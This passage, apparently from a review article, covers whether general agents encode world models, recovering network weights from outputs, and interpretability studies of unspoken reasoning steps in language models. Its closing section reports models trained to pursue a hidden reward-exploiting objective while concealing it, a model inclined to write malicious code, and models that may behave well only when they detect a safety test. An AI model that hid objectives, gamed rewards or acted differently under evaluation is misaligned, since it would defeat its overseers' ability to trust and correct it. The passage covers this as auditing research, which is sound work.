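|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

The paper states this in terms of a goal's depth, the number of steps the agent must complete in order. Each push of the door takes two steps, getting to the door and obtaining the right result, and the button adds one more, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. For the robot with δ = 0.2, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.051. This is looser than the example's error of at most 0.01 because the formula also has to cover much less favourable cases.

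For any δ below 1, a large enough N makes the estimate as accurate as anyone likes. An agent that achieves long goals at even a small fraction of the best possible rate must therefore make choices that depend closely on the true probabilities. Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the robot should bet on no openings in 100 tries, and the experimenter would estimate the probability as 0. The robot could do well at all these goals without any information that the door can open.

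The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed some goals completely and so did not meet the theorem's condition, but the method still worked well on average.

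However, each of these agents planned its actions with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but it does not test the theorem's more surprising claim that agents without a built-in model must have learned one.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all depend on what happens immediately after their first action. If two levers each opened a door with probability p, an agent that wanted the door open on the next step could pull either one. The levers would be equally good whether p was 0.1 or 0.9, so nobody could learn p by watching which one the agent pulled. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can use the behaviour of short-sighted agents, even perfect ones, to place any limit on the transition probabilities.

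### Agents that act at random or see only part of their world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The experimenter now looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to press red than blue. The error bound is larger for these agents, rising from 0.051 to 0.081 for the sticking door with N = 100 and δ = 0.2.

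For these agents, δ must also be below one half. A robot that chose between the buttons by tossing a coin would have an even chance of picking the better one. It would therefore always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

Cifuentes also proves a version for environments that the agent can't fully see, even if every state looks the same to it. The proof uses goals that refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door 100 times, without ever finding out whether it has succeeded. The only skill it needs is choosing the right button, which requires information about p.

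In practice, people are more likely to give agents goals whose success the agent can observe. Cifuentes points out that an agent could then perform perfectly without any information about the hidden states. A time penalty might also undermine the result, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy. The extension is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that agents in the real world must have learned its hidden parts.

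He also shows that simpler goals are enough. The robot chooses whether to aim for the door opening on all of r pushes or staying shut on all of s pushes. With s = 100 and p = 0.3, a perfect robot prefers the first option up to r = 29 and the second from r = 30, which narrows p to between 0.297 and 0.302. But near that switch, the chance of success is below one in a quadrillion either way. An agent would lose almost nothing by ignoring such goals, so it's hard to see why training would teach it to choose correctly between them.

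### Whether the agent contains the model

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that people can view even a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues use the term for a good approximation of the transition probabilities, and say that an agent contains a world model because the approximation can be calculated from the agent's policy.

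Lookup tables pose a strong objection to defining a world model by behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a program that correctly predicts every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, and they look for a world model in a network's activations instead.

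The same objection applies to the robot. Suppose a table stores the robot's first action for every k from 0 to 100, with "blue" for the first 30 entries and "red" for the remaining 71. The algorithm would recover p = 0.3 from this table exactly as it did from the robot, although the table doesn't calculate anything. Saying that a system "contains" a value might therefore mean only that the value can be derived from its policy.

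Richens and colleagues largely accept this. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model. This doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. They add that the policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations must also contain the information. This is correct, but the information may be in a form that no part of the network uses as a probability.

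A better reply is that whoever filled in the table needed to know p or work it out from experience, because the row of 30 blues and 71 reds records p to the nearest hundredth. The theorem therefore does constrain what training must have achieved, since it rules out an agent that succeeds at these goals while its policy carries no information about how the world behaves.

The theorem needs only about 100 goals for each transition, so a lookup table could store the answers. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and a table with 101 entries for each would fit easily on any computer. A table for a truly general agent would be impossibly large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, which is a good argument that an agent that handled all of them would have to work out its answers somehow.

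In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way, which could be the same for every state. By that standard, a heater that is always on could count as a model of the weather. The newer theorem uses "model" in a much stronger sense, because the recovered probabilities are enough to predict what the environment will do.

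In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the probability that the experimenter recovers is an intervening variable, since it summarises how the agent's choices change with k. It becomes a hypothetical construct if the experimenter also claims that the agent stores the probability and consults it before acting. The theorem doesn't show that the agent does this, and no further question about the door could show it either, because a table with the right entries would give the same answers.

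### Recovering the weights

A neural network's outputs can sometimes determine every weight in it. In 1994 the mathematician Charles Fefferman proved this for layered networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called its bias, and then applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If two such networks give exactly the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and the same weights and biases, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output.

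The changes that leave the network's output the same are reordering the units in a layer and reversing signs. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it does not affect the output. A layer of three units has 6 orderings and 8 combinations of signs, so it has 48 equivalent versions. These correspond to the 48 ways of relabelling the three elements in a circuit for the conditioning machine and swapping their "on" and "off" states.

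Fefferman's theorem requires that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the weights from one unit to two units in the next layer are not in certain simple ratios. Almost all networks with randomly chosen weights meet these conditions. The conditions exclude, for example, a network containing a unit with no connection to the output, because that unit's other weights could take any value without changing the output.

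His proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, which have an imaginary part as well as a real one. The outputs for ordinary inputs completely determine this extension. For ordinary numbers, tanh never goes beyond 1, but it becomes infinite at certain complex numbers, spaced π apart in the imaginary direction. Consider the network

y = 3 tanh(2x + 1).

The network's output becomes infinite at inputs whose real part is −0.5 and whose imaginary parts are π/2 apart. The weight on x divides the activation function's original spacing of π, so its size must be 2. The real part is minus the bias divided by this weight, so the bias is 1 if the weight is 2. The rate at which the output grows near these points then gives the remaining weight, 3. The only alternative is to reverse the signs of all three parameters, which gives the same function.

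In a deeper network, a unit in the second layer receives signals that become infinite at some points. Close to any such point, its input passes through infinitely many of the values at which tanh is infinite. The points where the second layer's output becomes infinite therefore cluster around those of the first layer, the third layer's cluster around the second's, and so on. Fefferman used this nested pattern to work out the number of layers and then the weights.

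### Networks with straight pieces

Many later networks use a different function, called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so Fefferman's proof doesn't apply, but the places where the pieces meet contain information about the units. For example, the graph of

y = 3 × ReLU(2x + 1)

is flat until x = −0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. This doesn't fix the individual weights, because ReLU(6x + 3) has the same graph. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's bias and all its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

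In 2020 Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert constructed, for every arrangement of layers in which no layer is wider than the one before, a network whose output function determines its weights up to reordering and this kind of rescaling. The same year, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed that both the arrangement and the weights can often be identified from the boundaries between straight pieces. With two inputs, each first-layer unit produces a straight boundary, while boundaries from later units can bend where they cross those of earlier ones, so the bends help to show which layer a unit belongs to.

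These results don't hold for every ReLU network. Suppose a unit receives a signal h that is never negative, and computes ReLU(−h − 1). Its output is always zero, and would also be zero if it computed ReLU(−2h − 1), so no experiment on the whole network could tell the two apart. In 2023, Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick used the term "hidden symmetries" for such additional ways to change a network's parameters without changing its outputs. Their experiments on networks with random weights suggested that hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper and less common as layers get wider.

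Transformers also have symmetries of their own. They compute how strongly one item in a sequence should affect another by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Doubling every number in the first list and halving every number in the second leaves the result unchanged, as do infinitely many more complicated changes. Anyone working from the outputs alone can therefore recover at most a family of equivalent weights.

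The theorems also assume exact outputs for every possible input, while a real investigator has finitely many outputs, each rounded to a few digits. Two networks with very different weights may give the same rounded outputs. Many commercial systems return only the generated words, without their probabilities, which gives the investigator even less information.

### Why the wiring is still open in general

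Fefferman's theorem is consistent with the earlier conclusion that many wirings produce the same behaviour, because it compares only networks built from the same kind of unit. An engineer who can use any parts can always produce the same outputs in another way, for instance by adding two units that cancel each other out. The theorem's conditions exclude such pairs.

Anderson could translate mental pictures into descriptions without changing behaviour only because he was free to adjust the processes that act on them. In Fefferman's networks the processes are fixed, because every unit must apply tanh to a weighted sum. If someone replaced two units' outputs with their sum and difference, tanh units could not usually compute the new values directly. The translations that tanh allows are reordering units and reversing their signs.

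If the units only added up their weighted inputs, this restriction would disappear. Two layers with weights A and B would act like a single layer with weights BA, and infinitely many pairs of layers have the same product. The particular curve of tanh is therefore what makes the weights identifiable, and an investigator has to know it in advance. A large enough ReLU network can approximate a tanh network to any accuracy over a limited range of inputs. An investigator with finitely many measurements of limited precision could therefore fit either kind, and would recover completely different weights depending on which they assumed.

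## Looking for the inferred state inside the network

A language model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first activate something that stands for Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it may link Dallas directly to Austin, since the two names often appear together in text. These possibilities correspond to the food-state and direct-link machines, with Dallas as the whistle, Texas as the food and Austin as the saliva. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, but an investigator who has the network's weights can record and change its activations while it runs.

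### How researchers found Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced this sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Like other transformers, it splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Attention layers move information between these lists, and other layers process each list separately. Most units in those other layers respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what any one unit represents.

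The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, a second network that imitates these units with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers then drew a graph of the features that were active for the Dallas sentence and their effects on each other, removed the weak effects, and grouped similar features by hand. In this graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to output the name of a capital. These features and the "Texas" features together activate features that make the model more likely to output "Austin".

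The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

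The researchers also replaced the intermediate state. They had identified the features that represent California by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This test changes the proposed hidden state directly, whereas revaluation changes an animal's experience of the food, and the experimenter has to infer what happened to the hidden state.

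The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a direct link and a route through Texas at the same time, much as a rat may have both kinds of association with one signal. The swap shows that the route through the intermediate state can outweigh the direct link, at least when the experimenter makes the new state strong enough.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to report successes. The graph doesn't explain any part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. It also doesn't explain why the attention layers connect particular tokens. For a multiple-choice question, it may show only that the model copied the letter of the right option, and not how the model identified that option.

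Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests was also automatic. The researchers held the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects before that layer had to match the graph. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

### Answers without a detectable intermediate

Models can also answer two-step questions with no sign of the step in between. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave language models 18 kinds of two-step task, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, and concentrated on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion weights. They looked for the intermediate word with the logit lens, which treats activations from partway through a network as if they came from the last layer and shows which words they would make most likely.

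They analysed questions for which the model could answer each step separately, and 12 of the tasks had enough correct final answers to study. When the model translated opposites into Spanish, the English opposite became a leading candidate before the Spanish word did. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director. The result was clear-cut in 82% of individual examples, where the intermediate either ranked first or second in some layer or never reached the top ten. Whether the intermediate appeared was only weakly related to accuracy.

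The geometry of the task was a better predictor. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. In some tasks, adding one fixed list to the numbers for any question word gives roughly the numbers for its answer, and the model tended to answer these tasks directly. How closely a task fit this pattern accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in how clearly the intermediate appeared. The logit lens could have missed intermediates that the model stores in another form, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar pattern with a second reading method and with interventions.

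A model can know both steps of an inference and still fail to combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when Llama could answer both steps separately, it got the combined question wrong in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. The food-state machine can't fail this way, because a whistle that turns on the food state must produce saliva. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that this happens because the intermediate has to play two roles. Learning which state Dallas is in trains a model to produce "Texas" as an output, while learning the capital of Texas trains it to use "Texas" as an input, so the activations that suit one role may not suit the other.

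The order of the steps can also be visible. In the model that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines, evidence for the intermediate builds up by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer starts to rise after that.

Behaviour alone can provide evidence for an intermediate state if the investigator can rule out a direct link between the question's subject and its answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues did this by searching about 4.8 billion public documents (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2024). They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document, which left 7,232. The Dallas question would fail this filter because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. They estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

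When the model knew both facts, the best of the 41 models they tested answered over 80% of the remaining questions correctly if the intermediate was a country, but only about 6% if it was a year. An intermediate state is a good explanation for the successes with countries, since the models had little opportunity to learn the answers as single associations. However, the researchers couldn't check most models' training data, so they may have missed some direct links. They also looked inside the models and found that the intermediate was clearer for the kinds of question that models answered more successfully.

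### Unspoken steps in later models

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported similar tests on several later Claude models, using a refinement of the logit lens. Let h be the list of numbers for a token at some layer, and let h_final be the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. The researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

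over a thousand varied texts. J describes how a small change in h would, on average, affect what the model says now or later. Multiplying h by J gives a ranking of the words that these activations make more likely. Each word also has its own direction in the space of activations, so an experimenter can take out one word and put another in its place while leaving everything else unchanged.

In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A swap could fail because it was too weak or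 because the word's direction matched the intermediate poorly, so the failures don't show that the model answered without the intermediate step.

The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any intermediate step. The researchers checked this by also swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the model used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

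The model can also use the same intermediate for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Some calculations involve more than one unspoken step. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in that order.

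In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them over enough layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. It also did much better on arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

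### What counts as a world model inside a network

Texas is only one intermediate fact, but researchers often make the larger claim that a network contains a world model. Li and colleagues use a diagram to set out conditions for this claim, and they illustrate the diagram with a robot vacuum cleaner.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The living room, with the robot in it |
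| X | The network's input | Camera images |
| Z | An internal space | Activations partway through the network |
| Y | The network's output | Commands to the motors |
| M | The world model | The robot's state on a simple floor plan |

The top row of the diagram is X → Z → Y, and W and M stand below it. An arrow runs up from W to X for the function α, by which the camera turns the room into images. The first part of the network turns images into activations by f₁, and the rest turns activations into motor commands by f₂. Splitting the network in this way is called factoring it through Z. Two more arrows lead to M: φ, which runs from the room to the floor plan, and g, which runs from the activations to the floor plan. Z contains the world model if

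φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

for every state w of the room, at least approximately. In other words, marking the robot's position on the plan gives the same result as filming the room, running the network partway and reading the position from its activations.

Both φ and g have to be simple, and researchers usually require g to be linear. Without this restriction, g could compute the position itself from the activations, and its success would show only that the activations had kept enough information from the images.

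Even when g is simple, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple map can read it directly from the input X. Statistics about which words occur together already contain rough linear information about geography and society, so a network that receives them may not have learned this information itself. Li and colleagues add a similar condition for the output. If a network's task is to report a review's mood, finding the mood in its activations is not very interesting.

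Whether the Dallas example meets the "learned" condition depends heavily on the test. If each city has its own entry in the input, a linear map can read the state from it by storing a list of cities and their states. A fairer test would fit the map to some cities and try it on others. The map would then fail if it used the input, because the entry for Dallas contains nothing about Houston, but it could succeed using the activations if the network represents Texas cities similarly.

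### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

A network can satisfy all these conditions and still not use the model. Suppose the first half of Z contains the robot's exact position, but f₂ reads only the second half. An investigator could decode the position perfectly, yet erasing it would not affect the motors.

Li and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "causal", for a world model that affects the output in a predictable way. Their example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The value of one unit varied with the mood of the review. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed this unit at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. This made the unit a causal model of mood, although it didn't determine every character.

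The same decodable state may affect some answers but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
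| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally easy to find in the activations whether the model had to name the language, answer questions about it or continue the text. But the model relied on the name only for the first two tasks. To continue the passage in Spanish, it must have used information about the language in some other form. A single point labelled "Spanish" in a functional diagram would hide this difference, just as U can include the food for one of a rat's responses and omit it for another.

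Interventions can also mislead. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that changing a combination of activations can affect a network's output through a path the network doesn't normally use. Suppose two activations are (0, 0) for one input and (1, 0) for another, and only the second activation affects the output. If an experimenter transfers only the part of the difference that lies along the direction (1, 1), the activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes, even though the second activation is 0 for both inputs. An effect on the output is therefore better evidence when the experimenter has also checked that the activations stay close to values that normally occur.

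### Similar outputs from different insides

Researchers can check whether networks with the same outputs are also similar inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2025) compares small networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so its outputs for all the points form an image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked from a set of random variations. The researchers used an ordinary training method to make other networks draw the same images.

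Changing one weight had very different effects in two networks that drew almost exactly the same skull. In the Picbreeder network, a single weight could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the network with ordinary training distorted the skull in ways that didn't match its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a "fractured entangled representation", because it splits up related information and mixes unrelated information. They suspect that large models have the same flaw, but a handful of small image networks can't establish this. The comparison does show that networks with nearly identical outputs can differ internally in ways that would matter in further training.

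A simpler case involves adding numbers on a dial, so that on a 12-hour clock 10 + 5 = 3. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned this kind of sum with 113 numbers. It represented the numbers as angles and combined them with formulas such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm in similar networks, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 5 lies towards 7:30, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies towards 1:30. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have midpoints on the line through 1:30 and 7:30, so the line a midpoint falls on gives the answer.

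This method works less well when two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre of the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint is |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre, which is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5. The networks compensated by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders. Both algorithms can give the right answer every time, but an observer who also saw the exact probabilities might be able to tell them apart, because the second algorithm is less certain for some pairs. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, so whether the networks work differently also depends on how much detail the observer describes them in.

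In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted such differences in 30 networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried this information. They tested each set by replacing its activations with those from another sequence and checking whether the output changed to match, which had to happen more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four.

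They repeated the test on six small language models from the GPT-2 family, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. OpenAI's original model needed three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and the other five needed two each. With a stricter threshold of 95%, even models that differed only in their random starting weights needed different numbers of heads. In one language model, the number of heads needed went from two to three and back to two during training, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

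He and colleagues also calculated how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The average number is at least

log(1/α) / D*,

where α is the accepted risk of wrongly making the claim, and D* is the information per experiment that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

They built two networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input after a fixed delay. D* is therefore zero for an observer who only sets the input and reads the output at that point. Recording one internal unit would favour the right network by odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units would do so after about four trials.

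### Why full access leaves several answers

Complete access to a network doesn't always lead to one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and an average of about 536 logical interpretations for each circuit.

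A simple circuit shows how one set of activations can have more than one interpretation. Suppose the first unit is on if at least one of two inputs is 1, the second unit is on if both inputs are 1, and the output is on if the first unit is on and the second is off. An investigator could equally say that the output is on when the two units differ. These descriptions disagree only when the second unit is on and the first is off, which no input can produce. The investigator could force the units into this state, but would then be observing something the network never does on its own.

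Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and looked for matches in the network. Several algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. If two explanations both predict what the network will do and how to change it, an engineer may not need to choose between them. They also point to proposals that an explanation should pass several different kinds of test. Many claims don't depend on uniqueness. For example, the claim that some pair of heads is enough for a task remains true if there are five such pairs. In an audit of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, He and colleagues could establish 220 with their statistical method. Having many circuits is a bigger problem for someone who claims to have found the only algorithm that a network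 uses.

Researchers often test whether a network follows an algorithm by choosing a map between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations. They use the map to change the activations for a step, then check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel proved that almost any network can pass this test for almost any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Their proof requires, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations.

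In the Dallas question, for example, suppose that a network links Dallas directly to Austin and Oakland directly to Sacramento, without representing any states. A complicated map could still label all the activations for the Dallas sentence "Texas" and all those for the Oakland sentence "California". Changing "Texas" to "California" would then mean replacing all the Dallas activations with the Oakland ones. The network would answer "Sacramento", and the test would seem to confirm that it had used the state, even though only the map linked the cities to states.

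Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice with language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't work out who received something, but a flexible enough map matched them to an algorithm for that task in 100% of tests. An unrestricted map gives an investigator much the same freedom Anderson had when he translated pictures into descriptions.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, as Li and colleagues do. This makes the test much harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple form, which may not always be true. The word swaps in the later Claude models are less open to this objection than a swap of whole activations would be. The researchers changed only two directions at each layer, both calculated from unrelated texts, and the same swap of France for China changed several different answers correctly. It would be difficult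 to attribute these results to the map rather than the network.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Investigators usually know what intermediate state they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could work without that knowledge. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was.

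The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then rewarded it for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to act on biases they hadn't rewarded, such as by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself.

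Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Its failure shows that inference from behaviour alone can fail when investigators with more access succeed, but not that it must. We also can't tell how much the activations helped, because the successful teams could search the training data too. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a team with the training data but not the weights, and another with the weights but not the data.

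The answers did contain clues. Lindsey and colleagues later asked the same model about top law schools and sampled 50 continuations after its list. It reminded the user to call the emergency services about crimes in 42% of them and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. Anyone who asked the right question could have noticed these habits, but what connected them to chocolate and poems would have been hard to guess. The best behavioural evidence of a general objective was that the model acted on biases nobody had rewarded, much as the rats gaped at a tone they had never gaped at in training. But the team without the training data couldn't know which habits the researchers had rewarded.

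Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in the model's activations that was active in texts about the invented biases. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 when they presented the same words without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would start an extra verse about its poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After the question about law schools, reminders about the emergency services fell to 6% and those about voting disappeared.

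By contrast, when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the effect came through routes that didn't involve the bias features. Training seemed to have produced a direct habit of recommending chocolate, as well as a weaker route through the general objective. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both contributed, which a reader couldn't have known from the recommendation alone.

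Later work has found other signs of hidden aims in activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a model trained to exploit reward models represented the words "reward" and "bias" internally without writing them, and that a model disposed to write malicious code did the same with "secretly" and "trick". The models' faults were already known, so finding these signs was easier than it would be in a blind audit.

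The same paper raises a problem for behavioural tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in a model's activations during safety tests, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that the model hadn't shown before. A model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use may therefore behave well in every test an investigator thinks of.

Behaviour-only methods have also done well in some newer audits. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues introduced AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Tools that examined activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the replies, especially when another model generated a wide variety of prompts. The agent had to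 identify a behaviour, though, whereas the teams in 2025 had to find the objective behind many seemingly unrelated behaviours.
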